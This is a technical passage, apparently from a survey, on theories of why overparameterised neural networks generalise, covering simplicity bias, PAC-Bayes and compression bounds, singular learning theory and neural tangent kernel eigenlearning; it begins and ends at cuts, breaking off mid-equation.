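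The number of parameters affects the bound only through a and b. Valle Pérez and colleagues therefore expect P(f) to stay about the same as a network grows, once it can express every function. A larger network has more settings of the weights, but each function keeps roughly the same share of them. That would answer the size question without referring to training.

The level of test error depends on a different quantity, the probability P(S) that a random network happens to fit the training set S. A PAC-Bayes bound limits the average test error ε of random networks that fit n examples:

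−ln(1 − ε) ≤ about ln(1/P(S)) / n.

Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated P(S) for 10,000 training images sorted into two groups of five classes. For a four-layer convolutional network, the resulting bounds on test error were 13.4 per cent on MNIST, 17.5 per cent on clothing images and 48.5 per cent on CIFAR-10. The trained networks' measured errors were 2.3, 7.1 and 32.0 per cent. The bounds are therefore loose, but they rank the three tasks correctly.

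The MNIST bound implies that a random network fits the 10,000 labels with a probability of about e^(−1,400), compared with e^(−6,900) for coin flips. For CIFAR-10 the probability is about e^(−6,600), which is enormously higher than for coin flips but only a small improvement per image. The functions that random networks tend to compute match handwritten digits much better than photographs. The calculation measures this match on each data set but doesn't explain it.

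### Training compared with random sampling

Suppose we drew a network's weights at random until the network fit the training set S. No one trains networks this way, but the case is useful because the functions that fit S keep the relative frequencies they had before. Each of them has probability P(f)/P(S), where P(f) is the probability that random weights produce the function f, and P(S) is the probability that they produce any function that fits S. This is the Bayesian posterior if P(f) is the prior. If gradient descent finds functions with about these probabilities, the bias of random networks carries over to trained ones.

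In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard and colleagues tested this by training a fully connected network a million times, from different random starts, to tell odd digits from even using 10,000 MNIST images. They stopped each run when the network first fitted the training set and recorded its answers on 100 test images. Each possible set of answers counts as one function, so there are 2^100, or about 10^30, possible functions. For comparison, they drew a million samples from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that describes random networks exactly in the limit of infinite width.

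The same few tens of functions made up 90 per cent of the probability under both methods. The 913 functions that appeared in both samples accounted for 97.7 per cent of the SGD runs and 99.96 per cent of the Bayesian draws. Average test error was 1.88 per cent for SGD and 1.61 per cent for the Bayesian samples. Results were similar for other optimisers, convolutional networks and a network that classified film reviews.

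The agreement is less surprising than the figure of 10^30 suggests, because any two methods that get about 98 digits in 100 right will mostly produce the few labellings that are wrong on one or two hard images. Mingard and colleagues also found that errors on different images were nearly independent, so the 100 error rates, one for each image, largely determine the probability of every function. The 1.61 per cent error matters more for explaining the level of test error, because sampling reached it on digits without following a gradient. But the infinitely wide network in this comparison doesn't learn features, so the experiment can't measure what feature learning adds on harder tasks.

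### Weakening the bias

If a bias towards simple functions causes low test error, weakening it should raise the error. The bias is hard to weaken in networks with ReLU units, because multiplying a layer's weights by ten mostly multiplies its output by ten, which doesn't change the answers. Tanh units behave differently because their output levels off for large inputs. Larger weights make them act more like switches, and in a deep network small differences between two inputs then grow from layer to layer until the outputs are unrelated. Physicists call this the chaotic regime.

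In the 2025 version of their study of seven-bit inputs, Louis and his co-workers built ten-layer tanh networks and set the spread of the random weights to either 1 or 8. They trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. The networks with a spread of 8 made far more errors on simple targets than those with a spread of 1, but both did badly on very complex targets.

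Even the weakened network strongly preferred simple functions. Its simplest functions were about 10^25 times more probable than the average function. That was still not enough, because the number of functions with complexity K grows as 2^K. If each has probability proportional to 2^(−αK), then together they have

2^K × 2^(−αK) = 2^((1−α)K).

With α = 1 the two factors cancel, and a random network is about as likely to compute a simple function as a complex one. With α = 0.9, the functions at a given level of complexity are together about a thousand (2^10) times more likely than those 100 bits simpler. The measured distribution was nearly flat for the network with a spread of 1 and leaned heavily towards complex functions for the other network. Mingard and colleagues prove that, in the limit of infinite depth, a fully chaotic network is equally likely to compute any function.

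The higher error in the chaotic networks could come from training rather than from a change in P(f), because the size of the starting weights also affects how gradient descent trains. Das and colleagues changed a ReLU network's test accuracy by 26 points by varying the size of its starting weights, which barely alters P(f) for ReLU networks.

Louis and co-workers provide better evidence by predicting what training would find. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs fits m random examples with probability (1 − ε)^m. A function that is wrong on 10 per cent of inputs, for example, has about a one in a thousand chance of fitting 64 examples. They estimated the chance of fitting the training examples at each level of complexity and multiplied it by the probability that a random network computes a function of that complexity. The result closely matched the complexities of the functions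 that SGD found, for three targets, several training-set sizes and both weight spreads.

They also tested the size question directly. They discarded every trained network whose function was more complex than a chosen limit, and then raised the limit. For a learner with no bias, once the limit passed the complexity of the target, error rose in proportion to the limit, as classical theory predicts. For the strongly biased network, error hardly changed, because training almost never produced the complex functions that a higher limit allowed.

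The evidence is weaker for MNIST and CIFAR-10, where the networks are too large for the full prediction. Fully connected tanh networks with larger starting weights or more layers produced more complex functions when sampled at random, and they had higher test error. Louis and co-workers also expect feature learning, which their account leaves out, to be important in explaining why deep networks beat other methods on large data sets.

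### Guessing until the data fit

On very small training sets, one can draw weights at random until a network fits the data. Chiang et al. (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, call this guess-and-check. They report that when training examples were few, guess-and-check and a gradient-free search method both reached test accuracy comparable to SGD. They conclude that the success of neural networks doesn't require a special bias in gradient descent. The volume hypothesis attributes this success to good solutions taking up far more of the space of weights than bad ones.

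Small differences in width can produce huge differences in volume. If a good region is 5 per cent wider than a bad one in each of 1,000 directions, its volume is 1.05^1,000, or more than 10^21, times larger. Bad solutions do exist. Valle Pérez and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment in which Wu and co-workers used an extra "attack" data set to push a network into solutions with test errors from a few per cent to nearly 100 per cent. Ordinary training rarely reaches such bad solutions. In *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, a standard convolutional network did far better than a linear model with each of 13 training methods, two of which don't use gradients.

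*Neural Redshift* (2024) accepts the guess-and-check result but attributes it to the architecture instead of the loss. The result held with a different loss function, but not when the network was replaced with an "unbiased learner", an architecture designed to have no preference for simple functions. The paper's explanation is that nearly all ordinary networks with random weights compute simple functions, and simple functions that fit the data tend to predict well. This preference depends on the activation function. In the experiments, ReLU networks kept it at any weight scale, while tanh networks lost it as their weights grew.

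In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) repeated the comparison and found a flaw in it. They used a small convolutional network, LeNet, on 16 MNIST images of the digits 0 and 7. For each method, they collected 2,000 networks that fitted all 16 images.

| How the network was found | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guess-and-check | 82.8% |
| SGD, starting weights between −1 and 1, as in Chiang et al. | 83.6% |
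| SGD, standard starting weights | 96.3% |

Starting weights between −1 and 1 are unusually large. They produce large outputs, so the loss is almost zero as soon as every training image is on the correct side of the boundary, and SGD practically stops there. With the smaller weights that engineers normally use, SGD keeps moving the boundary away from the training images. When Peleg and Hein started SGD from networks found by guessing, it improved nearly all of them.

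Guessing the labels at random would give 50 per cent accuracy. On this task the architecture alone accounts for the rise from 50 to about 83, and gradient descent adds another 13 or 14 points. The different sizes of the training sets could explain why *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* found a close match instead. With sixteen images, many different functions fit the data, so it matters which one the optimiser finds, while ten thousand images rule out most of the poor ones. Peleg and Hein also trained for 60 epochs, whereas the earlier runs stopped as soon as they fitted the data.

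Peleg and Hein widened several architectures without changing anything else. Guess-and-check, which uses no optimiser, stayed about as accurate, and the probability that a random network fits the data also stayed about the same, while the accuracy of SGD rose. So for these small tasks the architecture is enough to explain why wider networks don't overfit, but the improvement with width comes from gradient descent. Even the narrowest network had good settings of its weights, which SGD found with 400 training images but not with only a few.

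Deeper random networks fitted the data less often and predicted worse when they did. Deeper networks trained with SGD predicted either worse or about as well as shallower ones. Peleg and Hein don't extend this result to large data sets, where deep networks are known to do well. They couldn't test guess-and-check there, because each added example roughly halves the chance that a guess fits. Their largest training set had 32 images, which a method with no bias would need about four billion guesses to fit.

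*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, a theoretical study, reached different results for both width and depth. It analyses matrix factorisation, in which a model multiplies several matrices together to reproduce a target matrix. It proves that guess-and-check gets worse as the matrices get wider, so gradient descent does better, and that guess-and-check improves with more layers. There may be no general rule about how volume depends on size.

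### Small networks inside large ones

Guess-and-check experiments can't handle more than a few dozen training examples, but mathematicians can analyse the same procedure for training sets of any size. Buzaglo et al. (2024) did this for networks whose weights take a limited set of values, and *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) extended the method to continuous weights.

Suppose a small network computes the target exactly. A large network can compute it too, if some of its weights copy the small network and others are zero so that the remaining units have no effect. The weights that lead into those idle units can then be anything. If this fixes k weights, and each weight has q possible values, a share of at least q^(−k) of all settings compute the target. A bad setting, with test error above ε, fits n random examples with probability at most e^(−εn). Among the settings that fit, the bad ones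 are therefore outnumbered once e^(−εn) is well below q^(−k), so the typical error is at most about

ε ≈ k ln(q) / n.

The total number of weights doesn't appear. What counts is k, the number that one has to fix.

The argument has to change for continuous weights, because a random weight is never exactly zero. Madhow and Wang let every weight vary within a small range and show that this preserves the small network's output. If a network of width w and depth d can reproduce the target, a random interpolating network of width W and depth D has an error of at most about wdWD/n, ignoring logarithmic factors. The large network has about W²D parameters, so doubling its width quadruples the parameter count but only doubles the bound. Because the bound still grows, this only partly answers the size question.

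If a small fraction η of the labels is corrupted and the network must still fit them, the bound on error settles at about Wη when depth grows with the amount of data. This resembles the tempered overfitting of kernel methods, but the factor W makes the guarantee weak for wide networks.

Simplicity here means the size of the smallest ReLU network that reproduces the target to within a set tolerance. Unlike description length, this measure depends on the architecture. The resulting error bounds depend heavily on what is assumed about the target. If a target in p dimensions is known only to be smooth, Madhow and Wang bound the average error by roughly n^(−1/(1+2p)). With p = 30, close to the estimated dimension of CIFAR-10, the exponent is 1/61. For Barron functions, which a very wide two-layer network can represent with a limited total weight, their bound on squared error has an exponent of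 (p + 3)/(2p + 3), which is above one half in any number of dimensions. The learning rule is random in both cases and only the assumption about the target differs. Nobody has shown which assumption photographs satisfy.

### Singular learning theory

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory describes the same effect through volumes. Let V(ε) be the fraction of random weight settings whose loss on the true distribution is within ε of the lowest the network can reach. As ε shrinks, V(ε) falls roughly as ε^λ, where λ is the learning coefficient. A small λ means that nearly optimal settings remain fairly common even when ε is small.

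In a textbook model with d parameters and a single best setting, the loss rises as the square of the distance from that setting. The settings with loss within ε of the minimum therefore form a ball with radius proportional to √ε. Its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2), so the exponent λ is d/2. Neural networks are "singular" because whole curves and surfaces of settings compute the same function, which makes λ smaller than d/2.

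A network with three weights shows how. Let its output be a(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂), where the inputs are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. If the target is x₁, the excess squared error is

(ab₁ − 1)² + (ab₂)².

Two quantities have to be within about √ε of their correct values, so the volume is proportional to ε and λ is 1. If the target is zero, the excess error is a²(b₁² + b₂²). It is then enough for a to be within about √ε of zero, whatever the other two weights are, so λ is 1/2. The same network therefore has a lower λ for the simpler target, although counting parameters would give 3/2 in both cases.

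The coefficient determines how fast a Bayesian learner improves. After n examples, a setting with excess log loss ε has lost weight by a factor of about e^(−nε), so most of what remains is within about 1/n of the best. That is a share n^(−λ) of the original volume. The learner's total excess loss on the n examples is the logarithm of that shrinkage, λ ln n. One more example adds λ ln(n + 1) − λ ln n, which is about λ/n. Expected log loss on a new example is therefore

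lowest achievable loss + λ/n.

For λ = 1/2 and 1,000 examples, the second term is 0.0005 nats.

Extra parameters needn't raise λ by much. In a two-layer network with one output, a new hidden unit with 1,000 inputs adds over 1,000 weights. Setting its outgoing weight close to zero nearly removes its effect on the output, so the unit adds at most 1/2 to λ. This is the sense in which *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, a forum introduction to the theory, says that overparameterised models aren't really overparameterised.

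Several assumptions limit what the formula can explain. It describes a learner that averages over all settings of the weights in proportion to their posterior probability, which a single run of SGD doesn't do. It holds as the number of examples n grows with the network fixed, while overparameterised networks have more parameters than examples. The standard version also assumes that some setting of the weights reproduces the true distribution exactly. Watanabe extended it to cases where none does, such as when all the best settings make the same predictions, but the formula then gives only the gap between the learner's error and the lowest error the network can reach, which may itself be high.

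The predicted learning curves also differ in shape from most measured ones. For any fixed λ, the theory predicts that excess log loss falls as 1/n, so the task affects the curve's height but not its exponent. Measured curves usually fall more slowly, and their exponents vary between tasks. This suggests that real networks are probably still far from the theory's limit over the range that experiments cover.

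## Arguments over why simplicity should help

Experiments with random weights show that ordinary networks tend to compute simple functions even before training. Many researchers use this tendency to explain low test error. Many functions fit the training data exactly, but training finds simple ones far more often than others, where "simple" means that they have a small norm, vary smoothly or have a short description. Simple functions that fit the data predict new data well, so the trained network has low test error.

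Experiments give good support to the claims that training is selective and that it selects simple functions, and together these claims answer much of the size question. But whether the simple function that training finds is wrong on 2 per cent of new images or on 50 depends on the remaining claim, that simple functions predict well.

### Simple classes and simple functions

Classical theory proves that simplicity leads to a small generalisation gap, but Sterkenburg and colleagues object that its theorems concern a different kind of simplicity from the one in that claim. In the theorems, a whole class of functions is simple if it can't fit arbitrary labels, whatever its members are like. Suppose the mango shopper writes down 1,000 possible borders in advance and then tastes 10,000 mangoes. With 99 per cent confidence, every border's true error is at most 2.4 percentage points above its training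 error, whether the borders are straight lines or wild squiggles. The computer scientist Judea Pearl remarked in 1978 that the simplicity of the members is "only incidental" to such arguments.

In explanations of deep learning, by contrast, the class is enormous, and the single function that training picks out of it is supposed to be simple. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for single functions, and they doubt there could be one, because the simplicity of a function depends on the language used to describe it. A function with a short description in one encoding always has a long description in some other encoding.

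Their example is a family of curves with one parameter, sin(αx). Call a number x "good" if sin(αx) is positive and "bad" if it is negative. With α = 5π, the points 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 are good, bad and good. To get any pattern of labels on 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, write 0 for good and 1 for bad, and read the labels as the binary digits of a whole number A, with the label of 1/2 as the last digit and the label of 1/4 as the one before it. Then set α = 2π(A + 1/2). This works for any number of points, so the family has infinite VC dimension. Every curve in the family is as simple as possible if we measure simplicity by the number of parameters. But an α that fits 50,000 arbitrary labels takes 50,000 binary digits to specify, so its curve is complex if we count digits instead.

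Sterkenburg and colleagues conclude that the word "simplicity" is now used in place of a theorem. It makes a substantial assumption about the data look like an application of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simpler hypothesis. The classical argument for small hypothesis classes didn't assume that the world is simple. In a complicated world, a small class would fit the training data badly, and the high training error would show this. A network that interpolates has zero training error whether or not its bias toward certain functions suits the task, so a bad bias shows up only on new data.

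Classical theory never fully explained low test error either. It bounded the gap between training and test error, but users had to judge for themselves whether the function class contained a good function.

### Flexible models with a soft preference

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, thinks that existing theory covers most of what people find puzzling. He says a good learner combines a very flexible model with a "soft" inductive bias, which makes some functions less likely without ruling any out. He illustrates this with a polynomial, w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² + …, with a penalty on each squared coefficient, such as γʲwⱼ² with γ above 1. The curves y = x and y = x¹⁰ both pass through (0, 0) and (1, 1), but with γ = 2 the penalty is 2 for the straight line and 1,024 for the other curve.

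A polynomial of order 150 with a penalty of this kind fit structured data reasonably well and could also fit pure noise perfectly. In a test on three regression problems, a penalised polynomial of order 15 did at least as well as both the same polynomial without the penalty and a polynomial of order 2, at every training-set size. So a model can have far more parameters than it needs, and be able to memorise noise, without doing badly on structured data.

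Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, tried something similar with image networks. They averaged the outputs of a small convolutional network (GoogLeNet) and a large Vision Transformer, with a penalty on the transformer's share. The mixture matched the better network on CIFAR-10 (93.9 per cent accuracy) and on ImageNet (81.1 per cent). On CIFAR-100 it reached 72.0 per cent, three points below GoogLeNet alone.

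All this answers the size question well, but which prior is good depends on the data. The polynomial's penalty could instead be smallest for the highest powers. That model would be just as flexible and its preference just as soft, but it would need far more data to learn a straight line. Wilson makes much the same point about a textbook example in which polynomials of intermediate order do best, a result he blames on "a bad prior".

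He leaves open two questions that make up most of the problem of explaining why test error is low. He calls it a fascinating open question why larger networks seem to have a stronger bias towards compressible solutions. He also says it isn't entirely clear why neural networks are so efficient at learning features in high dimensions, which he regards as the main thing that sets them apart.

### Is there a theorem after all?

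Wilson's formal argument is the compression bound, under which a classifier that fits the training data and has a short code must have low test error. This theorem is about a single function and holds for every source of data, so it looks like the one Sterkenburg and colleagues can't find. They reply that the bound depends on a prior, or code, chosen in advance, and is tight only if functions that fit the data happen to be compressible under that code.

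Both sides are partly right. Short codes are scarce, so a function that has one is on a short list fixed in advance, like the shopper's 1,000 borders. The theorem would hold equally well for a code that gave its shortest strings to squiggles. Simplicity in any ordinary sense enters the argument only with the finding that, for photographs and a standard network, the short list contains a function that fits. One can check this by training the network and measuring the size of the compressed file, but the theorem doesn't explain why it is true of photographs and networks.

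### How compressible real data are

Goldblum and colleagues try to supply the missing fact by arguing that real data sets are highly compressible. The no-free-lunch theorem averages over all possible labellings, nearly all of which are incompressible. They argue that networks are also biased towards low Kolmogorov complexity, and that this is why one kind of model can work on so many problems.

Their first measurements used an ordinary file compressor. A collection of Amazon reviews compressed to 393 megabytes, compared with 837 after random shuffling, and a collection of recorded speech compressed to 8.36 gigabytes, compared with 9.69. These figures measure only the compressibility of the inputs. When Zhang and colleagues paired photographs with random labels, the photographs stayed exactly as compressible, but no model could learn anything from them about new labels.

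The measurements on labels are more relevant. If a network gives the true label a probability p, we can record that label in about −log₂ p bits. The 50,000 CIFAR-10 training labels take about 166,000 bits to write out directly. If a network gave each true label a probability of 0.8, recording them would take about 16,000 bits, plus the bits for the network's weights and for a program to decode everything. Goldblum and colleagues got that program down to about 2.5 kilobytes, or 20,000 bits. Counting all three parts, they compressed the labels of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and most of a set of tabular data sets to well below their direct length.

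They also wrote the columns of tables, on subjects such as airline delays, into the pixels of images and trained a small convolutional network on them. These images lack the spatial structure that convolution is designed for, but the network still predicted well, and a compression bound accounted for most of its performance. This partly answers the worry about description languages, because nobody had tailored the code to each problem.

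The labels, however, are compressible because a network has learned them. The calculation expresses the success of learning in bits, so using it to explain that success would be circular. Goldblum and colleagues do prove that compressible labels are necessary for learning. If labels are incompressible, no classifier of limited size can do appreciably better than guessing on a large enough data set.

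Labels can be highly compressible and still be hard to learn. A pseudorandom number generator is a short program that could label every image from a seed of a few hundred bits, but no practical learner would predict its next label. Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge that transformers fail on some problems with simple solutions, because they can do only a fixed amount of computation per input. Pixel shuffling is a more ordinary example. A short program can generate a fixed shuffle, so the shuffled task has almost the same Kolmogorov complexity as the original. Yet in the experiments of Lotfi and colleagues, the convolutional network lost its advantage when the pixels were shuffled. Low Kolmogorov complexity therefore can't explain why convolution lowers test error on photographs.

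Goldblum and colleagues' evidence on language models needs similar caution. GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, assigned exponentially lower probability to number sequences that needed longer formulas. The sequence 0, 3, 8, 15, for example, has a short one, (2 + i) × i. But GPT-3 was trained on a great deal of structured text, so this preference may come from training rather than architecture. To separate the two, Goldblum and colleagues generated sequences of 100 binary symbols with GPT-2 before and after training, and measured the length of the shortest pattern that produces each sequence when repeated. For uniformly random sequences, the average length was 98.36 symbols.

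| Model | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 base | 98.00 | 60.81 |
| GPT-2 medium | 97.99 | 48.41 |
| GPT-2 large | 98.00 | 46.34 |

With 100,000 samples per model, the untrained networks' preference for simplicity is clearly not due to chance, but in every row it is less than 1 per cent of the size of the trained networks' preference. On this measure, then, most of a language model's preference for simplicity comes from its training data. However, an average can hide a strong preference for a few very simple sequences, and such a preference did appear in a test with ten symbols.

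### Solomonoff induction as a foundation

Wilson also appeals to an ideal learner that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. It predicts the next symbol of a sequence by combining every computable prediction rule. Each rule starts with a weight that halves for every extra bit in its program, and after each symbol the learner multiplies the weight by the probability the rule gave that symbol. Wilson calls the learner "maximally overparametrized" because it doesn't limit how complex a rule can be.

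The combination has a strong guarantee, which Sterkenburg (2026) derives in one line in *Solomonoff Induction*. The probability it gives to any sequence is a sum that includes each rule's probability for that sequence times the rule's starting weight, so it is at least as large as each of those products. The learner's total loss in bits therefore exceeds that of a rule with weight w by at most −log₂ w. For a rule with a 1,000-bit program, the excess is at most 1,000 bits in total, or a thousandth of a bit per symbol over a million symbols.

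The guarantee shows that a learner can consider infinitely many hypotheses without harm. It is a weaker argument for simplicity, because it holds for any positive weights that add up to at most 1. If we gave the largest weight to a program a million bits long, the learner would pick up that program's pattern fastest. Preferring short programs is an additional choice, and which programs are short depends on the programming language. The usual defence is that changing the language changes program lengths by at most the length of a translator. That difference is negligible with unlimited data, but a translator of 20,000 bits matters when there are only 50,000 labels.

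Sterkenburg raises another difficulty, from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any predictor that a computer can run, one can build a sequence by always choosing the symbol to which the predictor gives a probability of one half or less. A computer can generate this sequence too, but the predictor never learns it. So no runnable method can learn every computable pattern, and Solomonoff's combination isn't computable. It can still serve as an ideal, but using it to explain a real network's test error would require showing that the network resembles it on real tasks.

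### The world, the data set or the domain

If simplicity helps only when the data are suited to it, we also need to explain why they are. Sterkenburg and colleagues consider several possible explanations but endorse none.

One argument is that the world is simple. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, for instance, proposes as a basic principle of reasoning that simpler propositions are more likely to be laws of nature. Sterkenburg and colleagues find this metaphysical assumption too strong to make so generally. Citing the success of machine learning as evidence that the world is simple would be circular, because the assumption was supposed to explain that success. Simple laws also don't guarantee simple labels. The rule that maps pixel values to the word "cat" may be complicated even though the physics of light is simple.

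Another possibility is that people introduce the simplicity when they build datasets. For CIFAR-10, people chose ten distinct classes and selected the pictures. Collecting and standardising data in this way may leave patterns that a machine can pick up, even if no one put them there on purpose. This is plausible for benchmarks but less so for internet text, where, as Sterkenburg and colleagues concede, we do little more than tag it as language.

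Studying one domain at a time has been the most productive approach. Robert Batterman and James Woodward do this for images in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*. They accept that training favours functions of low norm, but point out that this doesn't explain why such functions predict well. They look for the reason in the statistics of photographs.

Their main evidence comes from the 1990s, when Daniel Ruderman and William Bialek photographed trees, rocks and a stream in a New Jersey park. The strength of the brightness variations at spatial frequency k (how finely the pattern alternates) followed a power law,

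S(k) = A / k^(2−η), with η = 0.19,

so doubling the frequency cut the strength by a factor of about 3.5. The distribution of contrast kept its shape when they averaged the pixels in blocks of up to 32 by 32, as if zooming out. Ruderman later turned every pixel black or white, and the exponent moved only to 0.20.

Ruderman could reproduce the scaling with a toy model in which opaque shapes, each a random shade of grey, land at random so that some cover others. Two points on the same shape have the same shade and two points on different shapes have unrelated shades, so the correlation at a given distance depends only on how often two points that far apart lie on the same shape. If the apparent sizes of the shapes follow a suitable power law, so do the correlations. Real photographs are similar, with slow changes inside an object and sharp jumps at its edge. Batterman and Woodward argue that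 low-norm functions suit this mixture of slow and sharp changes. They add that few pictures fall halfway between a cat and a dog, so most of the data lies far from the boundary between classes.

This is a real property of images, and random labellings of random pixels lack it. The statistics show that a photograph is mostly smooth as a function from position to brightness. But the norm that training keeps small belongs to a different function, the classifier, which assigns a label to each photograph. Smooth photographs don't by themselves produce a smooth boundary between cats and dogs. Batterman and Woodward themselves say that correlations between pairs of pixels can separate one object from another in a picture but can't tell what the objects are. For that, they argue, networks must find correlations among larger groups of pixels, and the power law doesn't describe those.

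Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, examined the match by changing the network. They replaced ReLU with an adjustable curve that had about 50 control points. They repeatedly trained new networks with the curve and adjusted it to improve their accuracy on held-out data. On standard image classification datasets, the learned curves did hardly better than ReLU. When the search started from ReLU, it ended close to GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU that is already widely used.

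They then gave networks the same images and asked for the class as a number, so that a picture of a 7 should produce the output 7.0. ReLU networks did worse on this version of the task, and learned curves clearly helped. The networks with learned curves computed more complex functions, as measured by how much the output goes up and down between training examples. So the right amount of simplicity bias depends on how the task is posed as well as on the inputs.

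On 16 tabular data sets, ordinary networks generally did worse than decision trees, and networks with learned curves closed the gap. Teney and colleagues suggest that a small change in a table, such as a different day of the week, can change the answer abruptly, which seldom happens with images. The best level of complexity varied between tables and was low for some. This fits Goldblum and colleagues' finding that even an image network predicts tables well. A general bias towards simplicity may be enough to beat guessing by a wide margin, while the remaining error depends on how well the bias suits the task.

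Teney and colleagues ran these experiments on small fully connected networks. They also found image models that reached different accuracies at the same complexity, so the level of complexity a bias favors isn't the only thing that affects accuracy. Louis and his co-workers, who defend the simplicity account, also expect biases other than simplicity to explain much of the recent progress in large language models.

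If the match was not there from the start, engineers may have produced it by trial and error. Teney and colleagues interpret their image results this way, and a calculation by Goldblum and colleagues shows that such a search needs little held-out data. Someone could compare 100 million designs on 20,000 held-out examples and have 99 per cent confidence that the best design's true error would exceed its measured error by less than 3.4 percentage points. Trial and error could explain how people came to use architectures that suit photographs, but not which properties of photographs those architectures suit.

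### When the simple answer is a shortcut

A preference for simplicity can also lead a network to the wrong feature. If most waterbirds in a training set appear in front of water, the background is an easier guide than the bird. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, try to predict when a network will take such a shortcut. They treat it as a compressor that chooses the rule p with the smallest total

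L(p) + N × D(p),

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is here the number of training examples, and D(p) is the number of bits per label that the rule wastes compared with the best possible prediction.

Suppose the background rule takes 1,000 bits to describe and wastes 0.5 bits per label, while a rule based on the bird's shape takes 6,000 bits and wastes 0.1. The shape rule takes 5,000 more bits to describe but saves 0.4 bits per example, so its total is smaller once there are more than 12,500 examples. With less data, the network should use the background. If some elaborate cue, specific to the places where the photographs were taken, predicts the labels even better than shape does, then with enough data the network should switch to that cue and fail in new places. Between these two thresholds, simplicity bias favors the shape rule and protects the network from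 both shortcuts. The elaborate cue would still lower test error as defined here, since test images come from the same source as the training images, and would do harm only when the source changes.

Marty and colleagues tested this on MNIST digits that carried a colour and a small watermark, both related to the label. They estimated each feature's complexity by training networks on data in which only that feature was informative, then predicted the training-set size at which a network would switch from one feature to another. The predicted and observed sizes had a correlation of 0.976 across their configurations. When the colour was noisier, networks switched away from it at smaller training-set sizes, and when there were more watermark patterns, they switched to watermarks at larger ones. The theory predicts an abrupt switch, but real networks switched gradually. The theory also assumes that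 each rule uses a separate feature.

The success depends on how they measured L(p). They added up the extra loss that a network incurs while it is still learning a feature, so a feature counts as simple if the network learns it from few examples. Using the network's own learning speed as the scale avoids any argument about description languages. But the theory then takes the measured learning speeds as given, and the level question is why those speeds are what they are.

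## Solvable models of how network and task match

Theorists can calculate how fast a network in the kernel regime, where features stay fixed, will learn a given target. The calculation splits the target into parts that the network learns at different speeds, and test error depends on how much of the target lies in the fast parts. This is the most complete explanation so far of the level of test error in such networks. Solvable models of feature learning are newer and cover less, but they show why a fixed kernel can need far more data than a network whose features adapt to the task.

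### The neural tangent kernel

Suppose a network computes f(x), and one small step of gradient descent corrects its prediction on a single training example x′. The step changes each weight in proportion to that weight's effect on f(x′). The prediction for some other input x then changes by

step size × error on x′ × K(x, x′), with K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′),

where ∇f(x) lists the derivatives of the output with respect to all the weights. K is the neural tangent kernel. If K(x, x′) is large, correcting the network on one photograph also moves its prediction for the other. If it is zero, the correction has no effect there. The kernel measures how similar two inputs are for this particular network.

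In most networks K changes during training, because the derivatives depend on the weights. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that in fully connected networks with suitably scaled weights, K approaches a fixed function as the layers widen, and stays constant throughout training. A toy network with h hidden units shows why. Let

f(x) = (1/√h) × (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a_h b_h) × x,

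so that K(x, x′) is xx′ times the average of aᵢ² + bᵢ² over the h units. With 10,000 units, the output can change by about 1 when each weight moves by only about 0.01, because the small changes add up. The average of aᵢ² + bᵢ² barely moves, so K stays almost the same.

A fixed kernel K has eigenfunctions, or modes, which are functions φᵢ that the kernel only rescales. Averaging K(x, x′)φᵢ(x′) over all inputs x′ gives λᵢφᵢ(x), where λᵢ is the mode's eigenvalue. For inputs spaced evenly on a circle and a kernel that depends only on the angle between them, the modes are sines and cosines. Any target that the kernel can express is a sum of modes with coefficients vᵢ, and vᵢ² is the target's power in mode i.

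Jacot and colleagues showed that, with squared error, the remaining error in mode i shrinks during training as e^(−λᵢt), where λᵢ is the mode's eigenvalue. A mode with eigenvalue 0.001 therefore takes a thousand times as long to fit as a mode with eigenvalue 1. This faster fitting of modes with large eigenvalues is called spectral bias.

### One unit of learnability per example

Modes with large eigenvalues also need fewer examples. Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, derived a formula for the resulting test error with methods from statistical physics. Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, found a simpler derivation and a more readable form. They define the learnability Lᵢ of a mode, which is the fraction of the mode's coefficient that the trained model recovers on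 average. For n noiseless examples and an exact fit,

n = Σ Lᵢ, where Lᵢ = λᵢ / (λᵢ + κ),

test error = E₀ × Σ (1 − Lᵢ)² vᵢ², where E₀ = n / (n − Σ Lᵢ²).

The top line determines the threshold κ. The model has nearly learned the modes whose eigenvalues are far above κ and has learned almost nothing of those far below it. As n grows, κ falls and more eigenvalues exceed it. E₀ is a penalty that arises because a finite sample doesn't fully distinguish the modes from one another. It becomes very large when the first n modes have learnability near 1 and the rest near 0, which produces the peak of double descent.

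Simon and colleagues prove that the learnabilities add up to exactly n, for any kernel and any finite training set without repeated points. Each example adds one unit of learnability, and the eigenvalues determine how it is divided among the modes. A kernel can only be better at some functions by being worse at others. This resembles the no-free-lunch theorem but is far more useful, because it averages over one set of modes instead of every conceivable labelling. The error formula is less secure than this conservation law, because its derivation replaces the kernel's features with Gaussian random variables that have the same statistics. Experiments support this step, but nobody has proved that it is valid in general.

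When N modes all have the same eigenvalue, each has learnability n/N, and the formula gives an error of 1 − n/N. This equals the share of the signal that the equal-variance regression of Hastie and colleagues misses.

Unequal eigenvalues are more interesting. Suppose a kernel has 10 strong modes with eigenvalue 1 and 10,000 weak modes with eigenvalue 0.001, and we train it on 100 examples. We need the κ that solves

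10/(1 + κ) + 10/(0.001 + κ) = 100,

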